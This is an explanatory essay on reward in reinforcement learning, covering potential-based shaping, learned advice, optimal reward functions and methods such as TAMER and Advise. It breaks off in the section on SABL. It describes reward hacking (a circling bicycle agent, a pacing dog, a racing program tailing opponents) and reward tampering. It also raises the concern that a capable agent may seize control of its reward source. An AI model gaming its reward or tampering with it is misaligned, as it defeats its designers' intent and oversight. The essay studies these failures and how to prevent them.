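# Whether people should reward learning agents, and how the reward can be misread

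## What reward is, who supplies it, and how a learner can take it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from the consequences of its actions. The program, called an agent, acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour so that higher rewards become more likely. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play Go, race simulated cars and make robots walk, and since about 2019 they have also used it to bring language models' answers closer to what people prefer.

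In many of these cases people supply the reward, as a dog's owner supplies biscuits. Psychologists who study teaching, engineers who build learning programs and AI safety researchers have all worked on whether people should steer a learning agent this way. They have also studied what happens when the agent, or the algorithm that trains it, takes the reward to mean something the people giving it did not mean. Much of their disagreement stems from different ideas of what a reward is.

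### A dog, a path and a house

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) provides an example that introduces most of the vocabulary. A dog stands in one corner of a three-by-three yard of tiles, and the house is in the opposite corner. A four-step path runs from the dog to the house along two edges of the yard, and the remaining four tiles are garden. The owner wants the dog to reach the house by the path.

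The dog is the agent, and everything outside it, the owner included, is its environment. The dog's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation: on this tile go up, on that one turn right. Suppose the owner gives one biscuit, worth 1, when the dog enters the house, and nothing before that. The dog's return is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards usually counted for less. How much less depends on the discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight:

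return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, the biscuit is worth 1 to a dog about to step through the door and 0.9³, or about 0.73, to a dog at the start of the path. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent considers only the next reward if γ is 0, and gives later rewards more weight as γ approaches 1.

The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. The value of an action is the return the agent can expect after taking it. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the situation, which measures how much better the action is than what the policy would do there on average. For example, a half-trained dog on the last tile before the house goes in half the time and gets a biscuit, a reward of 1. The other half of the time it wanders into the garden, where the owner ends the lesson with no biscuit. The tile's value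 is 0.5, so the advantage of going in is 0.5. Once the dog goes in nine times out of ten, the tile's value is 0.9 and the advantage of going in is only 0.1, even though the biscuit is the same size.

### Where the number comes from

Sometimes the outcome of the task determines the reward. The program that mastered Go received 0 for every move until the game ended, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss (Mathewson, 2024, *The Reward Problem*). In other cases a person watches the agent and presses a button or a clicker when it does well. More often a designer writes a reward function, a formula that computes the reward from what happens. For the team video game Dota 2, OpenAI's engineers added up several signals from the game, weighted by how much they thought each one mattered. Sony's engineers, training a program to race in Gran Turismo, rewarded progress around the track and subtracted points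 for leaving it, hitting a wall or losing traction. The remaining source is a reward model, which developers train to predict human judgements and then use in place of the humans.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and people could not grade every answer that training produces, so they rank a sample of the model's answers. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, on those rankings to score each answer. In the usual form, the difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer one to the other. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In some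 versions, another model, rather than people, does the ranking. The language model therefore learns from an estimate of what people would have preferred. Those preferences vary because, as Mathewson observes, people disagree with each other and sometimes change their own minds from one day to the next.

Mathewson thinks reward comes from humans in every case he knows of. Even in Go, people decided that winning was what counted and chose a scoring convention that a computer could apply, since rule sets differ on a few rare endings. This seems right, and it makes the line between reward from the environment and reward from people less sharp. Still, people who reward only winning make one choice, after which the result of each game determines the reward, while people who press a button or give a bonus for good positions along the way repeatedly put their own opinion of good play into the signal.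 External reward is reward that people supply by hand, by writing a reward function, or through a model trained on their judgements. A bare win-or-loss signal is a borderline case.

Giving a learner bonuses along the way is called shaping. The term comes from the laboratory work of B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who made operant conditioning a field of study. Skinner trained animals by successive approximation. He rewarded the first crude movement in the right direction, then withheld the reward until the animal did something closer to the target, then closer again. A dog owner using this method gives a biscuit for the dog's first step along the path and, some days later, only for the third.

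In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) traces the machine-learning term back to this work, but its meaning has changed. In machine learning, the designer starts from the reward that defines the task, R, and adds a shaping reward, F, for intermediate steps. The agent trains on R + F, but the designer judges it on R alone. In the classical version, F stays fixed throughout training. Skinner's trainer removes the early rewards as the animal improves, whereas a fixed bonus keeps rewarding the first step long after the agent has mastered it. Whether this does harm depends on the form of the bonus. One form, given by a theorem from 1999, leaves the best policy unchanged.

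### Three ways to take a biscuit

On the textbook reading, the learner treats reward as a quantity to maximise and looks for the behaviour that brings in the most of it, discounted for delay. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, give the example of a small girl whose parents give her stickers for using the toilet. On this reading, the sticker is an incentive, and she will use the toilet again because she loves stickers.

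But the parents might have something else in mind. They might expect her to notice that they do not hand out stickers for nothing, and to conclude that using the toilet is the right thing to do. Here the reward is evidence of what the teacher wants. The learner's task is inference: it starts with some idea of which behaviours the teacher might be after, asks how likely the feedback so far would be under each, and updates. In symbols, where π\* is the policy the teacher has in mind and fᵢ is the feedback on action aᵢ in situation sᵢ,

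P(π\* | history) ∝ P(π\*) × the product over i of P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π\*).

Suppose the dog thinks its owner is equally likely to want it on the path or in the garden. It expects a biscuit nine times in ten for a correct step and one time in ten for a wrong one. One biscuit for a step along the path raises the probability that she wants it there from 50 per cent to 90. A second raises it to nearly 99, and by the fifth the dog has almost nothing left to learn. A maximiser, by contrast, values the fifth biscuit as much as the first, apart from the delay. People seem to treat punishment as evidence at least some of the time, according to Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*.

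Reward can also be a weight that strengthens whatever produced the act. The idea is old, and *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) compares the place in psychology of the tendency to repeat what is positive with that of gravity in physics. One large family of learning algorithms works this way. After the agent acts, the algorithm calculates which small change to the policy would make that act more probable, multiplies the change by the reward, and applies it. A reward of 2 changes the policy twice as much as a reward of 1, and a negative reward makes the act less probable. Many versions use the advantage as the multiplier, so an act that turns out no better than usual leaves the policy roughly unchanged. If the dog happened to bark as it stepped onto the path, the biscuit strengthens the barking too, at least until enough further trials separate the two.

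Such updates raise the return on average, so textbooks can describe the same procedure as maximisation. But no update requires the agent to represent the reward, let alone want it. Calling the algorithm a maximiser therefore doesn't settle whether the trained agent is one.

### Where meaning can be lost

For some tasks, it doesn't matter how a learner takes the reward. If the task is only to press a particular lever once, a learner that wants biscuits and a learner that wants to know what the teacher means will both press it. The difference starts to cause trouble when one action gives the learner the chance to take another.

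A reward can fail to match the teacher's intention before any learning takes place. Sony's engineers wanted a program that won races, and at first they rewarded progress along the track. When the program faced a fast opponent, it learned to follow behind, which earned plenty of reward without risking a collision. The algorithm was working as intended, but the reward formula left out something the engineers cared about. According to Mathewson, they then added a reward for passing other cars.

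A signal can also express what the teacher meant and still go wrong, because the algorithm is built on a different assumption about it. For example, the owner might give the dog a biscuit, meaning "that was right", for every step along the path towards the house, including the last, and nothing for turning back. A learner that treats biscuits as evidence of which steps are right will work out the route. A learner that maximises discounted reward, with γ at 0.9, will never enter the house. From the last tile before the door, going in earns one more biscuit, worth 1, and ends the game. Stepping back earns nothing at once, but alternating steps back and forward for ever earns a stream of biscuits worth about 4.7. Going in becomes the better choice only if γ falls below about 0.62, so that later biscuits count for less.

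This is a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that returns the agent to where it began with a net gain in reward. Punishment does not automatically remove it. In Ho and colleagues' 2015 version, the dog follows the path most of the way, cuts back through the garden, gets scolded and starts again. If the owner praises four of the six steps and scolds the dog for the other two, the loop still yields a net gain. She could break the loop by rewarding only the arrival, or by punishing retreat heavily enough to cancel the gains from advancing. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, most people training virtual dogs left such loops in place. The pacing dog and the car that tails its opponent are both examples of reward hacking, which means getting high reward without serving the reward's intended purpose.

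Even if the owner's signal is right and the algorithm reads it correctly, the training does not fully determine what the agent learns to do. If the biscuit tin always stood beside the door while the dog was learning, a dog that learned to go into the house, one that learned to follow paths and one that learned to walk towards the tin would all have behaved identically and earned the same biscuits. The owner cannot tell from the record of rewards which dog she has, but she finds out when she moves the tin into the garden.

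A clever dog trained with treats might learn to open the tin that holds them. Researchers call this reward tampering, which means getting high reward by interfering with the process that produces or delivers it. The standard framework rules it out by definition. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, places the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". That is a safe assumption for a program playing Go, but someone has to make it true for an agent that can write software or persuade the people who grade it.

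Researchers draw four conclusions about what people should do. Some would keep rewarding intermediate steps, but limit the bonuses so that they don't change the task. Others would keep human feedback but have the algorithm treat it as information about what people want, or about how good an action was, instead of as reward to maximise. A third group would leave reward to the environment, in line with the textbook's advice to reward a chess program for winning and never for taking pieces. The most sceptical would not base very capable agents on external reward at all, because an agent that pursues reward has a reason to take control of the source of that reward if it can reach it.

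## The case for shaping rewards that speed learning and leave the task unchanged

Engineers reward intermediate steps because learning from final success alone can take far too long. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so if a task needs twenty correct choices in a row, each between two options, the agent completes it about once in a million attempts. Every other attempt earns the same reward of zero, so those attempts don't show which changes to the agent's policy would help.

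The agent learns little even from its first successes. Many algorithms keep an estimate of the value of each action in each situation. After each step, they revise only the estimate for that step, using the reward it brought and the estimates for the situation it led to. So if the only prize lies at the end of a corridor, the first arrival improves just the estimate for the last step. The agent has to come back before the estimate for the step before that improves, and the prize affects estimates at the start only after many visits. Training can therefore take a lot of practice. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) mention in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that OpenAI's Dota 2 program needed 180 years' worth of play for each day of training.

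A bonus for partial progress helps with both difficulties, because the agent receives it early and soon after the action that earned it. But the agent may learn to collect the bonus and neglect the task.

### A bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and steer it to a goal 1,000 metres away. The task called for shaping rewards because a rider that keeps falling over will never find the goal by luck. In their first experiments, they gave the agent a bonus for progress towards the goal, with no penalty for heading the other way. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

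A bicycle riding in a circle moves toward a distant goal for half of each lap and away from it for the other half. The agent earned reward for moving toward the goal and lost none for moving away. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained and isn't discounted, 25 laps of a 20-metre circle earn as much as riding all the way to the goal, and the agent can keep circling to earn more.

A corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, is enough to reproduce the problem. The agent starts in cell 0, the game ends when it enters cell 3, and γ is 0.9. The designer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step back. Walking straight to the goal earns

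1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71,

while stepping between cells 0 and 1 for ever earns

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26.

Adding a prize for reaching the goal may not be enough. The agent would receive a prize of 2 on its third step, so the prize is worth 2 × 0.81 = 1.62 at the start. This raises the value of the straight route to only 4.33. The agent can earn 5.74, a little more than 5.26, by walking to cell 2 first and then pacing between cells 2 and 1. Entering the goal becomes the best policy only when the prize exceeds about 3.74. With γ at 0.99, the prize has to exceed about 48.7.

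Without discounting, no finite prize for reaching the goal is large enough to outweigh a loop that earns a positive reward. In Klassen's version, each step subtracts 1 from the reward, the designer adds 3 for every step forward, and the goal is worth 100. A step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that paces for long enough can earn more than it would by going to the goal, however large the prize. A designer could try to set the prize above what the best available loop earns, but in a task much larger than a corridor, finding that loop may be as hard as solving the task.

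*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes the same thing happening to a learning program in a 20-by-20 grid, which served as a simplified bicycle problem. The goal was in the bottom right corner, and the program earned a bonus for every move right or down. With practice, the program performed worse, going to the goal less often as it learned more about the loop.

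### A bonus that cancels out

In all these cases the agent gains by advancing and gives nothing back when it retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to correct this. The designer gives each situation s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and sets the shaping reward for moving from s to the next situation s′ at

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

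The score is like height on a hill. The agent earns reward for climbing and loses it on the way down. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of walking robots, describes this as rewarding improvement. An ordinary bonus for height, by contrast, would keep rewarding an agent that sat still on a ledge.

The theorem is that any policy that is best under R + F is also best under R alone, and the other way round. This is potential-based shaping, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the agent passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted total of shaping rewards is

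[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The opening bracket contributes γΦ(s₁), and the next one, multiplied by γ, takes the same amount away. The terms in Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way, and so do all the later ones. After T steps, what remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the game ends at s_T and the designer has given that final situation a score of 0, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) is zero. If the game never ends, the term shrinks towards zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the scores have upper and lower limits. Either way, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. If chance plays a part, this holds for every way the game might go, and so for the average. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

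The proof holds for all policies, good or bad, so, as Klassen notes, a policy that is nearly best with the shaping is also nearly best without it. Shaping lowers the value of a situation and the value of each action in it by the same amount, Φ(s), which leaves each action's advantage unchanged.

In the corridor, let each cell's score be its number, except that the goal scores 0.

| Step | Plain bonus | Potential-based bonus |
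|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | +1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = +0.9 |
| 1 to 2 | +1 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = +0.8 |
| 2 to 3 (goal) | +1 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 |

The straight route now earns 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 2 = 0. Each lap between cells 0 and 1 earns 0.9 and then loses 1 a step later, which is discounted to 0.9, so the lap also totals 0. Every other route from cell 0 totals 0 too, because that is the starting cell's score, so only the prize distinguishes the routes. With a prize of 2, the straight route is worth 1.62 and pacing between the two cells forever is worth 0.

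The agent loses 2 when it reaches the goal, which cancels the shaping reward it earned on the way. That reward totals 0.9 + 0.72 = 1.62, and a loss of 2 two steps later is also worth 1.62 after discounting. If the designer had left the goal's score at 3, an agent that arrived would have kept 2.19 of shaping reward. That would do no harm in this game, because it can end only at the goal, where the designer wants the agent to go. In a game with several endings, though, keeping different amounts of shaping reward at each one could change which ending is best.

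The designer also needs to use the learner's discount factor in the formula. Suppose she uses the plain difference in scores, so that a step forward from cell 0 earns 1 and the step back loses 1, while the learner still discounts at 0.9. Each loss comes one step later than the matching gain, so it counts for a little less. With a prize of 1, walking straight to the goal is then worth 1.09, but pacing between cells 2 and 1 is worth 1.47, so the learner again does better by pacing than by reaching the goal.

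### How necessary the form is

Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary, which people can easily take to mean more than it does. Plenty of other bonuses are harmless in particular tasks. In the corridor, the plain +1 does no damage if the prize is 10. The result concerns a designer who knows nothing about the task in advance: for any added bonus that does not have the potential-based form, there is some task in which it can lead to a worse policy. Ng and colleagues state the condition themselves, allowing that other changes may be safe if the designer makes further assumptions about the task. (Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is also always safe, but it does not tell the agent where to look.)

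For the case without discounting, course slides from Brown University (2024) start from loops, and the rest of the argument can be filled in as follows. If a bonus adds up to a gain around some loop, there is a task in which the agent does better to keep circling than to finish. If it adds up to a loss, there is a task, such as a patrol, in which the agent should circle but the loss deters it. A bonus that is safe in every task must therefore add up to zero around every loop. Any two routes between the same two places must then earn the same total bonus, because each forms a loop with the same way back. The designer can therefore pick a starting place, score every other place by the total bonus earned in reaching it, and recover the bonus for each move as the difference between two scores.

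Someone who knows the task can change the reward in more ways without changing which policies are best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of such changes for a given task. But knowing that a particular change is safe may require the knowledge that the agent is supposed to acquire.

Good performance also doesn't show that a bonus has left the task unchanged. Harutyunyan and colleagues also tried a plain bonus in a task where the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart. They rewarded it for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The agent did less badly than in the grid, because the aim was to keep going for as long as possible, and looping is one way to do that. But a policy that held the pole perfectly upright, which is optimal in the original task, would earn no bonus, so it was no longer the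 best policy once the bonus was added.

### Shaping as a first guess

The theorem compares finished policies. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves an equivalence that shows what the shaping does while the agent is still learning. It concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action a in each situation s. After action a in situation s brings reward r and leads to s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r plus γ times the highest estimate in s′.

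Suppose two such learners are in the corridor. The shaped learner starts with all its estimates at 0 and receives the potential-based bonus. The unshaped learner never receives a bonus, but its estimates for the actions in each cell start at that cell's score, which is 0 in cell 0, 1 in cell 1, and 2 in cell 2. Both step from cell 0 to cell 1. The shaped learner gets a bonus of 0.9, which is 0.9 more than it expected. The unshaped learner gets no reward but arrives in a cell it rates at 1, worth 0.9 after discounting, which is also 0.9 more than it expected. Both raise their estimate for that step by the same fraction of 0.9.

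On the next step, both learners have an error of 0.8. Neither has an error on entering the goal, because the shaped learner gains 2 and loses 2, while the unshaped learner gains the 2 it expected. Wiewiora proves that their errors always match if they have the same experiences, because if all their earlier changes matched, the next one must too.

Their estimates continue to differ by Φ(s), but the difference is the same for every action in a given situation, so the actions have the same ranking and the same gaps between their estimates. A learner that chooses based on those gaps therefore behaves the same way in either case. This includes learners that always take the action with the highest estimate, those that do so except for an occasional random move, and those that choose actions with probabilities that depend on the gaps.

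Potential-based shaping is therefore a first guess at how good each situation is. With a prize of 2, the true values of the three cells are 1.62, 1.8 and 2. The scores of 0, 1 and 2 were right for the last cell and too low for the others, but a learner that keeps trying its options will correct them. If the estimates are stored in a table, Wiewiora recommends writing the guess into the table instead of adding a bonus. He allows that shaping may still be useful where situations vary continuously and there is no table to fill.

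A bad guess can therefore also make learning far slower than it would have been without shaping, even when the designer satisfies the theorem. Wiewiora cites earlier analyses of tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal. If the starting estimates are too low, the time before the agent first finds the goal can grow exponentially with the number of situations and actions. If they are too high, and actions have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially. Whatever the agent tries then turns out worse than estimated, so it moves on to things it has not tried and searches thoroughly.

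The ideal guess would be the true value of each situation under the best policy. In the corridor, that means scores of 1.62, 1.8 and 2. Every step towards the goal then brings a total reward of exactly 0, including the prize. Stepping back brings a reward of −0.34 from cell 1 and −0.38 from cell 2. The agent finds out at once how bad each mistake is, without needing to look ahead. More generally, when the scores are the true values, the average reward for an action equals its advantage under the best policy.

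A designer who knew the true values would not need the agent to learn, so in practice she estimates them. Ng and colleagues' test cases, which Klassen describes, show that the estimate can be rough and that she can make it without knowing the best route. In one, an agent crosses a square grid from corner to corner and receives a reward of −1 per step. Each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. The score is minus the number of squares still to cross, divided by 0.8, so it is −18/0.8 = −22.5 at the starting corner of a ten-by-ten grid. In another, the agent must collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The score depends on how many of the five stages remain, counting the current one as half done, so an agent with two flags has half the estimated journey ahead of it.

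### Advice that is not a score

Most people give advice by saying "turn left here" or pressing a button when they like what they see, not by scoring every situation. Harutyunyan and colleagues show how turning such advice into scores can fail. In their example, an expert wants to encourage the same action in two situations and gives it a score of 1 in both. If the action leads from one situation to the other, the difference between the scores is 0 (ignoring discounting), and the agent learns nothing from the advice.

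They solved this by letting the algorithm find the scores. The expert supplies any reward function, A. Alongside its estimates for the real task, the algorithm learns a second set of values, Φ, using −A as the reward, and it uses the changing values of Φ as potentials. Once learning has settled, Φ(s, a) is on average −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action. The shaping reward, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), is therefore equal to A on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that the agent would receive the expert's advice as she gave it and that, if Φ started at 0, the best policy would stay the same.

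The two conclusions cannot both hold for every possible A. If the shaping reward equals A on average, the agent is learning from R + A, and some choices of A change the best policy, as Randløv and Alstrøm found. Behboudian and colleagues found the mistake in the proof. The proof cancels terms as in the 1999 theorem and leaves a correction equal to the starting value of Φ, which is 0. That is right only for the first action the agent ever takes, because the correction for a later action is the value of Φ at that time, and Φ has changed by then.

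Behboudian and colleagues checked this in a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a deliberately bad expert who rewarded every move away from it. The agent that used the original method never settled on the best policy, even when it was made to explore more. When they added the right correction, the agent found the best policy despite the bad advice. With the correction, however, good advice made the agent learn more slowly than no advice. Encouraging advice drives Φ steadily downwards, so the correction the agent applies when it chooses an action is more negative than the values it used for shaping earlier. This counts against the actions the expert recommended.

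Their own proposal does not change the reward. The agent learns one set of values from the task's reward, R, and another from the advice, and chooses actions by a weighted combination of the two. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of practice games. After that the agent uses only the values learned from R, so it can still reach the best policy even if the advice was terrible. This is closer to Skinner's practice of withdrawing early rewards than to a fixed bonus. In the small grid the agent recovered from bad advice, and in a 20-by-20 grid and the pole-balancing task it learned faster with good advice than without it.

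A weakness of these results is that Behboudian and colleagues adjusted the speed of the fade to the quality of the advice. In the small grid, the best setting removed the bad advice over about 5 games and the good advice over about 50. A designer who does not know how good her advice is has to guess the speed. A wrong guess will not rule out the best policy, but the advice will save less time than it was supposed to.

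### Agents that never reach the best policy

All these guarantees concern the best possible policy. In a large task, the agent may never find that policy, because its training ends too soon, it cannot look far enough ahead, or it cannot see everything that matters. Shaping can then change what the agent does after training, for better or worse.

Without shaping, an agent in the corridor that looks only one step ahead sees no difference between its options in cell 1 and picks at random. With the cell numbers as scores, it sees +0.8 for going forward and −1 for going back, so it walks to the goal. If the designer instead reverses the scores, giving cells 0, 1 and 2 scores of 3, 2 and 1, going forward from cell 1 brings −1.1 and going back brings +0.7, so the agent turns back every time. Both sets of scores satisfy the theorem, and an agent that could look far enough ahead would reach the goal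 with either, but whether the short-sighted agent gets there depends on the scores.

When the agent's limits matter this much, the designer may have no reason to keep the best policy fixed. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) argue that she should choose the reward that leads this particular agent to the highest average fitness across the environments it might face, where fitness is her own measure of success, separate from the reward. They call this the optimal reward function. They take the idea from evolution, since animals evolved to find many things rewarding besides reproduction.

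Singh and colleagues put an agent in a six-by-six grid divided by walls, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by 1 for each step the agent was not hungry, and drinking did not directly add to it. But the agent could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink it became thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and ran the agents for 75,000 steps.

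Agents rewarded only for not being hungry, which is exactly what fitness measured, did very poorly. The best reward function also penalised thirst, giving a hungry agent −0.05 at each step if it was thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Every function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in some way. Fitness depended a good deal on the size of the penalty, and peaked when the rewards for being thirsty and not thirsty differed by 0.04. Some functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that the agents kept drinking and ate little.

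A penalty for each thirsty moment is not potential-based shaping, since an agent can avoid it indefinitely by staying near the water. The penalty improved the agent's performance at the task even though it could have changed that task. The experiment did not test whether potential-based shaping would have done worse, because all 3,240 candidate rewards depended only on the agent's current condition, and none rewarded a change such as the moment of drinking.

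Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tie the benefit more directly to the agent's limits. Their agent hunted for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors, and the designer wanted it to eat as many as possible. They added a reward for actions the agent had not taken recently in the same place. This reward encourages a systematic search, though it has nothing to do with worms. Reaching a worm could require looking 8 steps ahead. Agents that could look that far gained nothing from the extra reward, and neither did agents that could not plan and moved at random. Agents between these extremes gained a lot, and in some cases one with the extra reward did at least as well as one without it that looked two steps further ahead.

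In a second version, the agent could plan any number of steps ahead but could not see a worm until it was on the same square. With the designer's own goal as its reward, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while an agent moving at random ate one every 167. With the best reward that Sorg and colleagues found, which gave nearly seven times as much weight to novelty as to eating, it ate one every 13 steps. An agent that could also keep track of where it had already looked ate one about every 9 steps.

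This is a strong argument against assuming that an agent's reward should always be its designer's goal, but it applies less as agents improve. Sorg and colleagues themselves conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a different reward, and their experiment with planning depth fits that conjecture.

Finding the right reward is also a problem. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, describes the existing results as weak mitigation, meaning that there are rewards that help limited agents. In the experiments with food and water and with worms, the researchers found those rewards by running agents with many candidate rewards and measuring how well each agent did by the designer's own standard. A designer who cannot run such a search has to guess, and unless her guess has the potential-based form, a better learner may find a loop in it.

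## The case for treating human feedback as information rather than reward

Potential-based shaping keeps a designer's bonuses from changing the task, but only if the agent loses as much for each retreat as it gained for the advance. A person who presses a button when she likes what she sees doesn't balance her feedback this way. She misses steps, changes her mind, and praises a dog for returning to the path without having penalized it for wandering off. Early systems still gave such feedback to the learner directly as reward. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) recounts that later researchers found a learner uses the feedback more efficiently as information about which actions to take.

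On this view, people can keep praising and scolding as they like, but the algorithm has to change. It should use their feedback to infer what they want, instead of trying to collect as much praise as possible. How well this works depends on what the algorithm's designers take praise to mean, and designers have interpreted it in several ways.

### Predicting the trainer

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions led to a delayed reward. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that an attentive human trainer already makes this connection. She can see that a move will cause trouble later and scold the agent for it now. Her feedback is a label on what the agent has just done that already takes the consequences into account.

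Their framework, TAMER, follows from that assumption. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action a in situation s, and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It does not add up the feedback it expects on later steps, which amounts to setting γ to 0.

This is enough to stop the dog from pacing back and forth for biscuits. On the last tile, a TAMER dog predicts feedback of 1 for going in and 0 for turning back, so it goes in. The pacing dog counted the future twice, because its owner had already considered the future when judging each action, and the dog then added up the future rewards it expected.

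People take time to react, so the agent also needs to know which action a button press refers to. Knox and Stone assume that nobody responds in less than 0.2 seconds, and they divide the credit for each press among the actions that could have prompted it. In one of their tasks, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they treated every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely. When the trainer presses the key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets a quarter, and the two before that get three-eighths each. When the trainer does nothing, the agent learns nothing, because she may have looked away or left satisfied.

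Human judgement helps a TAMER agent learn quickly at first, but it also limits how well the agent can play. Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, using one key for approval and another for disapproval. After two practice runs, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. A standard algorithm that Knox and Stone ran on the game's own score reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Methods that search directly for a good policy had reached hundreds of thousands of lines, but after thousands of games. Most trainers gave up by the fifth game because they did not think they could teach the agent to play any better.

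Researchers disagree about whether TAMER treats feedback as information rather than reward. A survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), places it among the methods that interpret feedback as a reward function, and the agent does choose the action it predicts people will reward most. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a later version, VI-TAMER, that sums the predicted feedback over future steps with γ close to 1, which makes it a maximiser in the ordinary sense. The 2009 version is not, because it ignores future feedback. That is justified only if the trainer already considers an action's later consequences when giving feedback.

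### Labels as votes

TAMER still turns approval into a number. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, object that nobody knows what number "yes, that's right" should become. When they tried the conversion in two small video games, the best value was 100 in one and 1 in the other. In the second game, any larger value could make the agent loop endlessly. They propose treating each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about whether the action was correct.

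They assume that the teacher knows the correct action but that some of her labels come out wrong. Let C be the probability that a label is right. If an action is correct, the probability of a particular record of r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones is Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ. If it is incorrect, the probability is (1 − C)ʳCʷ. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives a result that depends only on the difference Δ = r − w:

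P(action is correct) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If C is 0.8, one "right" label makes the action 80 per cent likely to be correct. Two labels make it 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94 per cent, and three make it 98.5 per cent. Six "right" labels and four "wrong" ones give the same 94 per cent as two "right" labels. If C is 0.5, the labels are no better than coin tosses, and the formula returns 50 per cent however many the teacher gives.

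The agent also learns from the game's own reward, so it has two estimates of which action is best. The Advise algorithm multiplies them. Suppose there are two possible actions, left and right. Experience of the game gives left a 30 per cent chance of being best, while the teacher's two labels give it 94 per cent. The products are 0.3 × 0.94 for left and 0.7 × 0.06 for right, which puts left at about 87 per cent. If the agent had already been nearly certain from experience that right was best, two labels would not have changed which action it favoured.

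A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, complained that counting labels turns them into values. Δ is a number, but the agent doesn't try to accumulate it, and the calculation doesn't include anything the agent might collect on later steps.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a program as the teacher so that they could control how often it gave feedback and how often the feedback was right. When the program labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, on a scale where 0 means no improvement over learning without feedback. Adding the same feedback to the reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. The advantage was less consistent when the teacher was more realistic. When the program labelled half the actions and got 80 per cent of the labels right, Advise scored 0.13 in Pac-Man, while another method, which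 used feedback to bias the agent's choice of action, scored 0.25.

The simulated teacher also fitted the formula unusually well. Its errors were random, and the algorithm assumed that each situation had exactly one correct action, so where a game offered several, the experimenters took 10 points off all but one.

### When the teacher stays silent

TAMER and Advise both ignore a trainer's silence. But if an owner praises every correct step and never scolds, the dog can infer from her silence that it made a mistake. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) introduces Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), an algorithm that can make this inference. More than half of the trainers in the paper's studies usually praised correct actions and didn't respond to mistakes.

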